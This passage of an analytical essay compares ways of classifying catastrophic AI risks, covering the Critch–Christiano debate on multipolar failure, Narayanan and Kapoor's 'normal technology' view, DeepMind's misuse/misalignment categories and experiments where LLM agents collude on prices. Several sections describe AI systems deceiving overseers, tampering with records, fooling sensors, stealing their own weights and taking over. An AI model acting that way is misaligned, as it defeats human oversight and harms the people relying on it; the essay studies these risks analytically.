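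Some critics think this approach makes "AI safety" too broad. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes Mike Solana of the venture capital firm Founders Fund, who called it "totally absurd" to confuse threats to civilisation with the question of whom an image generator depicts. The worry is reasonable when designing categories, since almost any social problem can be part of a sociotechnical system. The NTSB mostly avoided this problem by linking Uber's culture to specific missing safeguards, such as the second operator.

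### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give institutions an even larger role. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They think AI may transform society, but they expect people and organisations to stay in control of it, and they reject the idea that AI is an agent that determines its own future. They therefore argue that the companies that develop and deploy AI should be mainly responsible for preventing accidents, with regulation where the market gives them too little incentive.

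Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to races between companies, which Critch would treat as a process no one controls. American clothing factories, meatpackers and steamboat operators all raced to the bottom on safety. They argue that such races end once regulation makes companies bear the costs of poor safety. They also think safety helps explain which self-driving car companies succeeded. Waymo was the most careful and did best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

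A few car companies are a small sample, and Narayanan and Kapoor provide a counterexample themselves. Social media companies have competed to make their feeds rely more on recommendations, and regulators have been slow to act, partly because it is hard to show that a feed caused a particular harm. Their argument is therefore strongest for harms like Herzberg's death, where it was clear whose car was involved. They also exclude military AI, so their argument does not cover scenarios like Critch's Flash War.

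Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can put meaningful probabilities on AI catastrophes and do not expect experts to agree, so they want policymakers to focus on *resilience*, which means acting in advance to limit the damage from many kinds of shocks. Their suggestions include protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report incidents, hiring more technical experts into government and helping defenders find weaknesses in important software. In a companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they should have made it clearer that resilience also helps with more diffuse risks.

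They oppose policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands, because these concentrate power and create single points of failure. But they acknowledge that some of the measures they favour, such as encouraging competition and openly released models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever existed.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society, because organisations and institutions adapt slowly. But organisations that are slow to adopt AI may also be slow to build safeguards against it. Noema's 2026 essay *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes AI capabilities as advancing far faster than the institutions meant to govern them. Its example is a US government order that Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, which the company disabled for every customer within hours. The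 institutions acted quickly in this case, but customers the order did not target also lost access.

### Organisations as one category among four

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) list organisational risks as one of four sources of catastrophic risk, and link each source to a kind of cause. Malicious use has an intentional cause, AI races have an environmental one (competitive pressure), and organisational risks have an accidental one. Rogue AI, meaning systems that people can no longer control, has an internal cause.

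The list resembles Yampolskiy's, except that "environmental" refers to competition, not cosmic rays. It draws on all the approaches to classification, since malicious use is defined by intent, races by a process, and rogue AI by the system's own behaviour. This makes it easy to match categories with remedies. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend restricting access to the most dangerous systems to prevent malicious use, regulation and international cooperation to slow races, a better safety culture within organisations, and research on controlling AI.

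The disadvantage is that one event can fit several categories. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, a race leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its AI systems leaks, and someone uses it to do harm. They describe the causes in their classification as proximate, so this case would presumably go under malicious use. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had objected to this focus on the last step.

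Linking organisations with accidents is also slightly misleading. Uber did not intend to kill anyone, but it deliberately removed the second operator. A reader who looks only for accidents may overlook decisions like this one, which had a clear business reason and could have been reversed.

### Systems that work against their overseers

The main objection to relying on institutions is that most of them are better at catching faults than at catching a system that works against them. Investigators could reconstruct the Uber crash to a fraction of a second because the car had recorded what it detected and did. Uber could test its repairs by simulating the scene again. Both methods would be much less reliable with the kind of system Carlsmith wanted to put in a separate category, which might behave well in the simulation or tamper with the records. A safety department could then follow all its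 procedures and still approve a dangerous system.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. They argue that organisations will not let a system make important decisions until it has proved reliable on less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tries to steal them, its owner will shut it down long before it runs a factory. This argument is a good answer to worries about a system that takes instructions too literally, but a poor answer to worries about deception.

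They treat deception separately, as an important but ordinary engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, which gives them an advantage over someone trying to tell whether a person is lying. Developers can also use other AI systems to detect deception. If a deceptive system gets through, it still faces defences outside the model, such as secure infrastructure and financial controls.

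Some of these defences were designed to stop deliberate opponents. Banks have more than one person approve large payments partly because employees sometimes steal. The cybersecurity principle of *least privilege*, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, gives each user only the access they need, which limits the damage that intruders and careless employees can do. The objection is therefore stronger against institutions modelled on accident prevention than against those modelled on security. It is still disputed whether such measures would work against a system more capable than the people running them, though the incidents of 2026 provide some early evidence.

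Even good controls work only if someone uses them. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, Uber's camera recorded the operator looking down for more than 26 seconds. Uber did not monitor its operators live, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had ever reviewed her recordings. With that level of oversight, the company would have had little chance of catching an AI system that was trying to avoid detection.

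## Would aligning every AI system prevent collective failure?

Suppose developers made every AI system reliably do what its owner wanted. Carlsmith wrote that he would feel substantially better in such a world, but Critch doubted that it would be safe. In 2021 Critch argued about this with several alignment researchers in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The most active were Christiano; Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI; and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment.

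Debate over this question has mostly been about the Production Web, Critch's story of automated companies that outgrow human control. An agent-centric scheme can classify the story as misalignment and treat competition as background if aligning each system with its owner would have prevented the ending. Otherwise, the scheme has no category for the story.

### What happens to the shareholders

Kosoy thought the story was about ordinary misalignment, since the management software was not aligned with the people who owned it, but agreed that having many systems can create extra problems. For example, systems that serve different people might interact in ways that leave everyone worse off. An aligned system might also have to compete with an unaligned one already in use, and would lose if its safety made it much less capable.

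Critch had described each company's objective as, roughly, maximising production. Christiano asked why the companies would stop serving their shareholders. He argued that an aligned company would still automate, trade and invest as efficiently as it could, but would use the proceeds for its owners, who need food and oxygen. If food or oxygen ran short, the company's systems should work as hard to secure them as they did to build factories. An aligned chief executive who foresaw the danger would also explain it to the board.

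Critch replied that the board would already have given up those conversations. In his scenario, the automated chief executive at first meets regularly with the board, which corrects it. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to carry on without them. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board prefers speed. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law may hinder. In Critch's view, the system follows its instructions throughout, and the company becomes worse for people because the boards fail to bargain with one another.

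Christiano did not accept that such a system was aligned. He considered it a standard example of misalignment if a system keeps the board happy in the short term while moving further from what the board really wants, or if it behaves well only when someone can check. He thought a board should be able to let an aligned system work quickly and unsupervised, because the system would still be trying to help.

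Another commenter suggested that the disagreement might depend on how much work the meetings involve, which Critch's story leaves open. If a small team could correct the system in a couple of days, it was probably only slightly misaligned, and competition caused most of the harm by removing an easy check. If correcting it took much of the effort that went into training it, the system was badly misaligned from the start.

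Another commenter questioned whether companies serve their shareholders even now. A company can raise its share price by polluting the place where a shareholder lives, or by destroying a competitor in which that shareholder also owns shares. An AI system that maximised the share price might therefore do what the company had asked while harming the people who own it. This seems a good answer to Christiano's question, because single-single alignment assumes an owner united enough to act like one person, and the shareholders of a large company may not be.

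### Powerful states with honest advisers

Even if companies could not reach an agreement, a government might impose one. Shulman pointed out that a few states held most of the world's economic power. By his figures, the United States produced over $20 trillion a year, or over $40 trillion together with its NATO allies and Japan. China produced over $14 trillion, and the world total was more than $130 trillion. The AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. These states already regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they had avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

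He then imagined that each government had highly capable AI advisers that did not lie to it. They would tell leaders that continuing would kill everyone, including them. Within a country, the advisers would help the government stop a company or its products from seizing power. Internationally, the governments that mattered could force a slowdown. They would be few enough to negotiate, and they could give up a lot for safety and still stay ahead of smaller competitors. Shulman expected them to be motivated the way nuclear powers are to avoid war, which is a stronger motive than the general goodwill that climate policy often relies on.

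This argument directly challenges the version of the Production Web in which companies move to countries with looser rules, because large states could put pressure on those countries. Shulman mentioned some of its limits. The balance could change if AI let small companies or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could prevent it. He also thought that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he considered this unlikely. Overall, he thought reasonably effective one-to-one alignment would remove "a supermajority of the risk".

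Critch asked Shulman for the probability that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control over their technology and its safety until humans became extinct against their will. Critch's own estimate was at least 10%. He gave at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world. Both figures were much lower than three years earlier, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

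These odds do not measure how often aligned systems would fail collectively. Shulman replied that a rebellion by AI systems could easily involve software from several companies or countries. One developer might release an unsafe system rather than lose its lead by making the system safe, and others might follow. Such a catastrophe would involve many parties and count towards Critch's 10%, but it would still depend on misalignment.

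Critch also doubted that leaders would react in time. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. One develops a subculture that cares more about efficient business. The change is too subtle to prompt the two cultures' leaders to meet and regulate it. The subculture's companies make its country more productive, and by the time this worries the other country, the subculture is too powerful for its own country's leaders to suppress. The second country then lets a similar subculture grow. In this example, the AI systems are aligned with the people in the subculture, who do not care enough about human survival. Honest advisers would presumably notice a slow change better than human leaders do, but someone would still have to act on their advice.

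#### An honest mistake about war

Another commenter adapted the Flash War, Critch's story about two countries with automated deterrence, so that nobody in it is malicious or deceptive. Leaders on both sides hand military decisions to AI systems that they wrongly believe are competent. Trying to help, the systems recommend threatening immediate retaliation. They explain this to their leaders and believe it is safe. Something then triggers the retaliation, and the war moves too fast for anyone to stop it.

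Shulman found it hard to believe that leaders would hand over control so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. An AI trusted with launching nuclear weapons should at least be good at forecasting the risk of a nuclear war. The commenter answered that leaders might see a system do well in many areas and wrongly assume it was good at forecasting that risk too, particularly if rushed. Leaders have also trusted overconfident military bureaucracies.

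This is probably the clearest example in the exchange of a catastrophe among aligned systems. Alignment in Christiano's sense is about what a system is trying to do, so an aligned system can try to help and still be wrong. Better alignment would not save these two countries, but better forecasting or an agreement not to automate retaliation might. Shulman's objection is about how likely the mistake is, and it gets stronger as the systems become more capable.

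### What restraint costs

Critch expected companies that only wanted more resources to beat those that also cared about something else. Millidge raised the same worry in a December 2025 talk, published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, and traced it to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*. AI systems can copy themselves very quickly, so they might end up competing for bare survival. Human values would then disappear, assuming that holding them does not help anyone compete.

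Christiano answered that the competitive disadvantage is real but tiny. He compared someone who saves 95% of their income with an economy in which people save 99% on average. After the economy had grown 10,000-fold, he wrote, the person's share of it would have fallen "by about half".

The loss is smaller than that if wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction saved. If the economy grows 10,000-fold, the person's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000 to the power of 95/99, or about 6,900, so they keep about 69% of their original share. The economy would have to grow about 28 million-fold before the share fell by half. On this simplest reading, Christiano understated his case, but other assumptions give other answers. For example, people would lose more if they spent a fixed fraction of their total wealth each year, rather than of their income.

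The result depends heavily on people saving almost all their income, which they can do comfortably only if they are already very rich. Christiano noted elsewhere in the thread that the world saved about 25% of its income. If people kept saving 25% while automated companies saved nearly everything, then after a 10,000-fold expansion people would be ten times richer but hold only about a thousandth of their original share. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment, since people could live well but have almost no say.

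Christiano was also optimistic because keeping people safe and comfortable would take a very small part of such a large economy, and because taxes usually transfer far more from high savers to low savers than this effect does. But his calculation assumes that people begin with something to invest and that the systems managing it keep paying them. Somebody who lives on wages has little to invest. The boards in Critch's story have plenty, but they have lost control of the companies that hold it. The calculation therefore shows only that competition by itself need not ruin owners who keep control of their property.

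### Systems that are nearly aligned

Critch thought that Christiano treated alignment as something a system either has or lacks, while he treated it as a matter of degree. He considered it unsafe to round a number close to 1 up to exactly 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>, while 1 stays at 1.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that failures are independent, meaning that one system's failure doesn't change the chance that another will fail. Under that assumption, if each of a million systems has a 99.99% chance of behaving well, the chance that all of them do is 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. AI failures are unlikely to be independent, because many systems are copies of the same model. If all million were identical and met the same conditions, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance that all behaved well would be 99.99%. In the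 other 0.01% of cases, though, the failure would be worse because no healthy systems would be left to help.

In the calculation, one failure is also enough to ruin everything. With a million independent systems, we would expect about 100 to fail. That might be disastrous if each controlled nuclear weapons, but an economy can usually survive 100 bad companies. Critch's point is more persuasive if the systems form a chain, in which each designs or instructs the next and passes on 99.99% of what its owner wanted. After a million steps, hardly any of it would remain unless someone corrected the errors along the way.

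#### A game between two systems

Another commenter asked whether Critch had in mind two nearly aligned systems, each putting 90% of the weight on human values and 10% on controlling resources, whose competition makes the Earth uninhabitable. The commenter gave no payoffs, but a simple set of numbers shows how this could happen.

Suppose two AI systems can each compete for resources or hold back. Human welfare starts at 10 and falls by 1 for each system that competes. If only one competes, it gains 10 units of resources and the other loses 10. If both compete or both hold back, neither gains any. Each system's score is 0.9 times human welfare plus 0.1 times its own resources.

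| | Second system holds back | Second system competes |
|---|---|---|
| First system holds back | 9 each | First gets 7.1, second gets 9.1 |
| First system competes | First gets 9.1, second gets 7.1 | 7.2 each |

If the other system holds back, competing scores 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 10 = 9.1, and holding back scores 9. If the other system competes, competing scores 7.2, and holding back scores 7.1. Competing is therefore the better choice whatever the other system does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both systems compete and score 7.2, although each would have scored 9 if both had held back.

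Changing the systems would solve the problem. Competing gives a system 10 more units of resources and reduces human welfare by 1 unit, so it stops being worthwhile once the weight on resources is below one eleventh (about 9%). Changing the rules would also work. A fine of slightly more than 1 unit of resources for competing would remove the advantage, if someone could enforce it.

Systems need to be better aligned when the stakes of competing are higher. If a lone competitor gained 100 units instead of 10, and the one that held back lost 100, the weight on resources would have to be below about 1%. This supports Critch's preference for treating alignment as a matter of degree, because a level that is sufficient in one market may be too low in a more competitive one.

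The same table also applies to two perfectly aligned systems. Suppose each system's owner puts 90% of the weight on human welfare and 10% on their own resources, and each system does exactly what its owner wants. The numbers are the same, so the outcome is too. Single-single alignment preserves any rivalry between the owners. In principle, then, a collective failure can happen even if every system is aligned with its owner, though in this example aligning every system with humanity would prevent it.

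Both owners would sign an enforceable agreement to hold back. Kosoy thought that owners with aligned systems could ask them to design better ways to cooperate, and that the systems would have reason to adopt these if there was even a small chance that others would too. Another commenter asked why Critch's automated chief executives, many of whom should see the same danger, would not propose such a scheme to their boards. In the commenter's 90/10 example, systems guided by what people would approve of might also refuse to compete, since people would not approve of the result. These are good reasons to expect aligned systems to handle the dilemma better than people do, but they do not guarantee an agreement, particularly if neither side can check whether the other is keeping it.

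### How much of the dispute is verbal

Critch's post reminded Christiano of a story he had written some months before, and he published it a few days later as *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. Compared with what he expected, alignment in the story is somewhat harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is still worse. He placed the story at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these, so it was not his main prediction.

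People in the story know that their AI systems may try to look good instead of doing good. They use more AI to measure results and make the systems harder to fool. This works for a while. But AI does a growing share of all work, and the human share becomes too small for the checks to keep up. Eventually the systems can deceive every sensor, and people can no longer tell a good world from one that only appears good. By then, humans are dead or have lost power.

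The plot of Christiano's story is so close to the Production Web that one commenter called the difference just semantic. Critch's version emphasises competition, while Christiano's title refers to a failure of alignment. Critch asked whether the machines were misaligned only as a collection or each one was misaligned individually. Christiano said that every machine was misaligned, and that none was trying to help people but failing because of how it interacted with the others.

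In his newsletter summary of both stories, Shah wrote that coordination failures and alignment failures each made them much more plausible, and that the stories would no longer be convincing if people eliminated or greatly reduced either problem. Critch agreed, and added that the problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment, which would take skill at both cooperation and alignment to solve. Christiano thought they broadly agreed.

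The answer therefore depends partly on what "aligned" means, since the same events can be described in two ways. If "aligned" is a yes-or-no term with a high standard, the automated chief executives in the Production Web are misaligned, and aligning every system would have saved humanity. If alignment is a matter of degree, each system may be aligned well enough to satisfy its buyer, while all of them together are not aligned well enough for people to survive. Critch expected companies to deploy a system once it was reliable enough to give them an advantage, which is a lower standard than being safe for everyone.

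The yes-or-no version could become true by definition if any bad outcome counts as proof that some system was misaligned. Christiano avoided this by looking at what the systems knew and wanted. In his reading of the Production Web, each system knew it could have done something much better for its owner and did not care. The military advisers in the adapted Flash War would pass his test because they believed their plan was safe. The two systems with slightly selfish owners would also pass. These cases show that at least some collective failures are possible without misalignment, whichever vocabulary one prefers.

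They also disagreed about what researchers should do. Critch argued that large technology companies already had good reasons to make their systems obey them, so an additional researcher would do more good working on bargaining and cooperation. He did not want existing alignment researchers to switch topics. Christiano replied that companies might be satisfied with misaligned systems that kept the board happy and passed audits, and that few people were working on alignment. Shah thought alignment was the better choice for technical research, but that a person's own interests mattered more than the difference between the two topics.

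Shulman thought the most important coordination problems would arise earlier, between the humans developing the systems. If so, aligned advisers may arrive too late to help with the race to build them. Alignment might prevent a Production Web, but people would first have to cooperate to get enough time to achieve it.

### Where Christiano and Critch went from there

Christiano has since become much more worried, mostly about misaligned systems. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he guessed that a failure to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, a figure that already accounted for the chance of success. In November 2026, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, gives his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems with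 their own goals would be in charge of what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military.

Paul Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview published the same month, he gave a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year unless development slows (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This higher figure covers only whether AI would be capable of a takeover, not whether one would happen.

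One of his lectures, reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), also bears on Shulman's argument about powerful states. According to the lecture, an AI system resisting a government could recruit human allies and set people with different aims against one another. People might not be able to tell whether the AI was causing the trouble or a government or company was abusing it. This suggests that states may need most of the powerful systems to be aligned, and not only their own, before they can act as decisively as Shulman expected. It does not refute his argument, which assumed that governments had honest advisers.

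Christiano still thinks the cause is in the systems. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes his concern that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, which is also the starting point of his 2021 story. But he first wants a constraint on companies. Patel reports that he wants AI laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligent system during development, and the laboratories could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Critch could have made the same argument, since it is about competitive pressure.

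Critch has continued to worry about the slow process. In an October 2024 post, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he said he moved into healthcare partly because of the danger of "industrial dehumanization", in which an automated economy gradually stops serving human needs. He responded by helping to build an industry whose business is looking after people.

### Experiments with groups of AI agents

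Researchers have begun to test these questions on a small scale by putting several language models in the same market or giving them a shared resource. The experiments don't involve anything close to a catastrophe, but they can show whether agents that each serve their own side well also produce a good result for the group.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms and told each agent to maximise its own firm's long-run profit. The agents could see past prices but could not talk to each other, and nobody suggested that they collude. They still settled on prices above the competitive level. The agents served their owners well by increasing the firms' profits, but the simulated customers paid more.

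Prices depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. They were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions reminded the agents that undercutting a competitor usually sells more of a product. Changing the agents therefore reduced the problem without removing it, and a firm would have little reason to choose wording that made it less money. This is a modest case of what Critch described, in which every system satisfies its owner and people outside the arrangement are worse off. Here, though, the owners benefited, whereas the Production Web eventually kills them.

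In GovSim, a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five agents share a resource such as the fish in a lake. The fish that remain each month double, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. The agents can therefore take 50 tonnes a month from a full lake, or 10 each, indefinitely. If they take much more than that, the stock eventually collapses. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, and even the best sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs.

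These agents fished for themselves, not for separate owners, and they often failed to serve even their own interests, because an empty lake is no use to any of them. Piatti and colleagues attribute much of the failure to poor reasoning about how each agent's catch would affect the group in the long run. Agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone did the same, and they overused the resource more when they could not discuss it. Changing the agents and changing the conditions around them therefore both helped. The failures look more like those of the incompetent military advisers than like a bargaining problem between capable systems, so better models might do better.

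However, more reasoning does not always improve cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had language models play a game in which each player can keep its tokens or contribute them to a common pool, which grows and is then divided equally. A player does best by keeping its tokens while everyone else contributes. Players could also choose between a group that allowed them to punish one another and one that did not. Some ordinary language models maintained high cooperation, but reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series struggled to cooperate.

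The players again had no separate owners. Keeping its tokens is sensible for a single player, but if every player does so, the group ends up with less than it could have had. Using a different model improved the outcome, but the reasoning models still did poorly when they had the option of joining a group with punishments. The o1 models are now old, and the result may not apply to current ones, but it is still evidence against assuming that a system's ability to cooperate improves automatically with its ability to reason.

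*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of remedy more directly. Its agents ran firms and decided how much to produce, in a market where earlier agents had learned to collude. The first condition had no special rules. In the second, the agents' instructions banned collusion. In the third, public rules set penalties, and separate software looked for signs of coordination and applied the penalties. Each condition had 90 runs.

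Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and in 5.6% of runs with enforced penalties. The written ban, which was an instruction to each agent, made no reliable difference. As in the pricing experiment, collusion benefited the firms at their customers' expense, so the agents were arguably serving their owners by colluding until the penalties made collusion unprofitable.

That result supports Critch's emphasis on the conditions under which systems compete, but a sentence in a prompt is a weak test of alignment. Training the agents to care about customers might have worked better, if the firms had been willing to use such agents. Enforcement was also easier than it would be in a real economy, because the software had a full record of what the firms did, and the firms could not lobby to change the rules or move to a country that lacked them.

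## Should categories follow who can intervene?

Someone who accepts that aligned systems can fail collectively may still prefer agent-centric categories because they think a taxonomy should group risks by remedy. A category is useful if its risks call for the same defences and someone can build them, whatever else contributed to the harm. Shah and colleagues give this reason for the categories in Google DeepMind's safety strategy.

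Agent-centric schemes sort risks by abstract features, such as which actor has bad intent, instead of by subject areas such as cyberattacks. Suppose an AI model breaks into a power company's network. If a hacker told it to, the developer might have prevented the attack by vetting customers or training the model to refuse. If the model did it on its own initiative, vetting customers would not have helped, because the model itself was the adversary. The damage could be identical in both cases, and a scheme with one category for cyberattacks would put them together.

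### DeepMind's four areas

| Area | What happens | Key driver | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | Keep dangerous capabilities away from bad actors |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | Better training and oversight, with access limits and monitoring in case they fail |
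| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realising it | The real world is complex | Testing, gradual deployment, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes |
| Structural risks | People, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and no single one is at fault | Incentives, culture and so on | New norms and institutions, often different for each risk |

Developers can do most about misuse and misalignment. Against misuse, DeepMind tests whether a model can help someone cause severe harm, and adds security and restrictions if it can. Against misalignment, it tries to train the model well, but also plans for failure by treating the model like an employee who may be disloyal. Mistakes involve no adversary, so Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to work about as well for AI errors as for human ones.

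"Bad intent" is only a rough guide to where Shah and colleagues draw the lines, because they use "knowingly" very broadly. A loan-screening system that has learned to reject applicants from minority groups counts as misaligned, even though it isn't plotting against anyone. If a chatbot jokes about death to a user at a funeral, that counts as a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral. The distinction makes sense as a way of sorting by remedy, though it seems odd to call the loan system an adversary. An engineer could in principle find the cause of the loan decisions inside the model or its training, but examining the chatbot would not reveal the funeral. Shah and colleagues say that the other three areas also require looking at how people are using the system.

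Shah and colleagues say their areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and are not a categorisation. For example, a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They would respond with defences from both areas. This overlap would be a serious flaw in TASRA's tree, where each disaster should have exactly one place, but it matters little in a plan for building defences.

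A developer that deliberately used its own model to seize power would fit none of the four areas, because by these definitions misuse and misalignment both go against the developer's intent, and structural risks are harms that nobody intends. The case would fit Ngo's "misaligned coalition". The omission is understandable, since a company's access controls will not stop the company itself, but it shows that a scheme based on remedies depends on who would apply them. A government listing risks by its own remedies would probably put this case near the top.

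### What a developer leaves to others

Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their research plan because they think mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm. Defences that can stop an adversary should usually stop an honest error too, and dangerous industries already take precautions. They mention that severe harm is more plausible in scientific research, where an AI system might develop a destructive technology without realising what it could do, and in the military, where competitive pressure could lead to deployment despite the risks. The military case is also partly a structural risk, a category the plan leaves out as well.

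They exclude structural risks partly because a developer has limited power over norms and institutions. They also argue that each risk often needs its own solution, and that people may have to decide politically what would count as one. Finally, they argue that the causes develop slowly enough that, in principle, there is plenty of time to counteract them.

The point about time is the least convincing. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will lose the means to respond while the process is still under way, in which case even many years would not be enough. Slow causes can also have sudden effects. Automated trading spread through the stock market over years, but the flash crash of 2010 took minutes.

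One objection to this way of sorting is that it makes the remaining risks look secondary. The structural risks that Shah and colleagues set aside include humanity gradually losing control, dictatorships that AI makes harder to overthrow, and a society that locks in its values because everyone asks the same assistant for moral advice. They call these problems serious and describe structural risks as a much bigger category than mistakes. Even so, people who learn the subject from a scheme built around what a developer can fix might conclude that misuse and misalignment are the real dangers and that everything else matters less. Students could easily neglect structural risks for this reason when choosing a research topic, as could officials when deciding what to regulate.

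One reply is that this is a division of labour. A surgery textbook can leave out clean drinking water without implying that clean water saves fewer lives than surgery. Shah and colleagues call technical solutions only half of the picture and want broader agreement on standards to prevent a race to the bottom on safety. They also expect technical work to help with the other half. If developers could train a model to meet any target, governments could set rules that are hard to define precisely. For example, a law might forbid companion apps from exploiting loneliness, but companies could comply only if they knew how to train their models not to do it.

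This seems a fair defence of one company's research plan. It defends the categories in general only if somebody else is working on the other half, as water engineers are in the case of surgery, and if what a developer does can be separated from what an industry or a government does.

### Changing one firm or all of them

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch questions the second assumption. He argues that a group walking to a restaurant can be easier to redirect than one of its members when the group's consensus is fragile. Suggesting a new interpretation of what everyone agreed can take less effort than pressing one person to break the agreement.

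Critch gives the race to the bottom on AI safety standards as an example of a RAAP, since a company that keeps its standards falls behind. A safety manager who wants stricter testing at one such company has to argue for losing business. A regulator can avoid that problem by imposing the same testing on every company, so the bigger change may be easier to get. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch develop the idea, commented as tkgilbert that it makes more sense to look at the whole market than at what particular firms may do. He would ask whether there are monopolies or unions, and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators.

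Suppose five firms compete for three places in a market, and each deployment has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that all three deployments are safe is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 85.7%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 14.3%.

If campaigners forced a reckless company out of the market and an equally risky one took its place, the total risk would still be 14.3%. The same would be true if they forced out two companies and both were replaced in this way.

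Suppose researchers find a technique that halves the risk of each deployment. If all the firms use it, the total falls to 7.3%. If only one does, the total is 12.0% if that firm stays in the market, and 14.3% if the technique slows it down so much that a competitor replaces it. A regulator could instead license only one deployment, which would reduce the total to 5%. To do as well as the licence, the technique would have to cut the risk of each deployment to about 1.7%.

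These figures assume that the systems fail independently. If they are so similar that they all fail in the same circumstances, the results change.

| Change | Chance of disaster if systems fail independently | Chance of disaster if systems fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 5% |
| One firm leaves | 14.3% | 5% |
| One firm uses the technique and keeps its place | 12.0% | 5% |
| All firms use the technique | 7.3% | 2.5% |
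| One licensed deployment | 5% | 5% |
| One licensed deployment, with the technique | 2.5% | 2.5% |

If the systems are identical, the licence is useless and the technique is as effective as ever. Real systems are probably somewhere in between, since developers use similar methods but not the same model. Choosing between these remedies therefore requires knowing how similar the systems are, which cannot be determined by classifying the danger as misalignment or competition.

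The example also leaves out that the licence would give one firm a great deal of power, which is the sort of concentration Narayanan and Kapoor oppose. The risk of the licensed deployment might not stay at 5% either, because a firm without competitors could take longer over testing or become careless.

The example suggests that it is wrong to classify alignment research as the agent-centric remedy and regulation as the structural one, because alignment research that every firm adopts is not a one-agent intervention. A single laboratory may invent the technique, but getting from 14.3% to 7.3% requires all three firms in the market to use it. The two firms outside the market would also have to be willing to use it, or one of them could skip it and take a place from a slower competitor. By the one-agent counterfactual, the remaining risk is largely structural even though the remedy is a way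 of training models.

The same applies to protecting models from theft. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, Google DeepMind acknowledges that its security measures have their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly. One would expect this if a thief can steal a similar model from whichever company has the weakest security.

A technique can spread without a regulator if customers prefer safer systems, since firms may adopt it to compete. Critch cites policy research showing that industries have also had races to the top and to the middle, and that competition probably works differently in different industries. A safety technique might spread within months if it also makes a model more useful, but might never be used outside the laboratory that invented it if it doubles the cost of training.

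This complicates the case for grouping risks by remedy. Two kinds of misalignment may need the same sort of training but completely different measures to get companies to use it. The agent-centric category still helps an engineer by grouping them together, but whoever has to persuade the five firms mainly needs to distinguish safety measures that pay for themselves from those that do not.

### What the official schemes chose

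If developers concentrate on their own half, official bodies are the obvious place to look for the rest. The European Union's main list of categories is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. The code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to meet legal obligations under the EU's AI Act. It specifies four "systemic risks":

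- models helping people to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or contributing to accidents with such materials
- humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- models enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- models enabling the strategic manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

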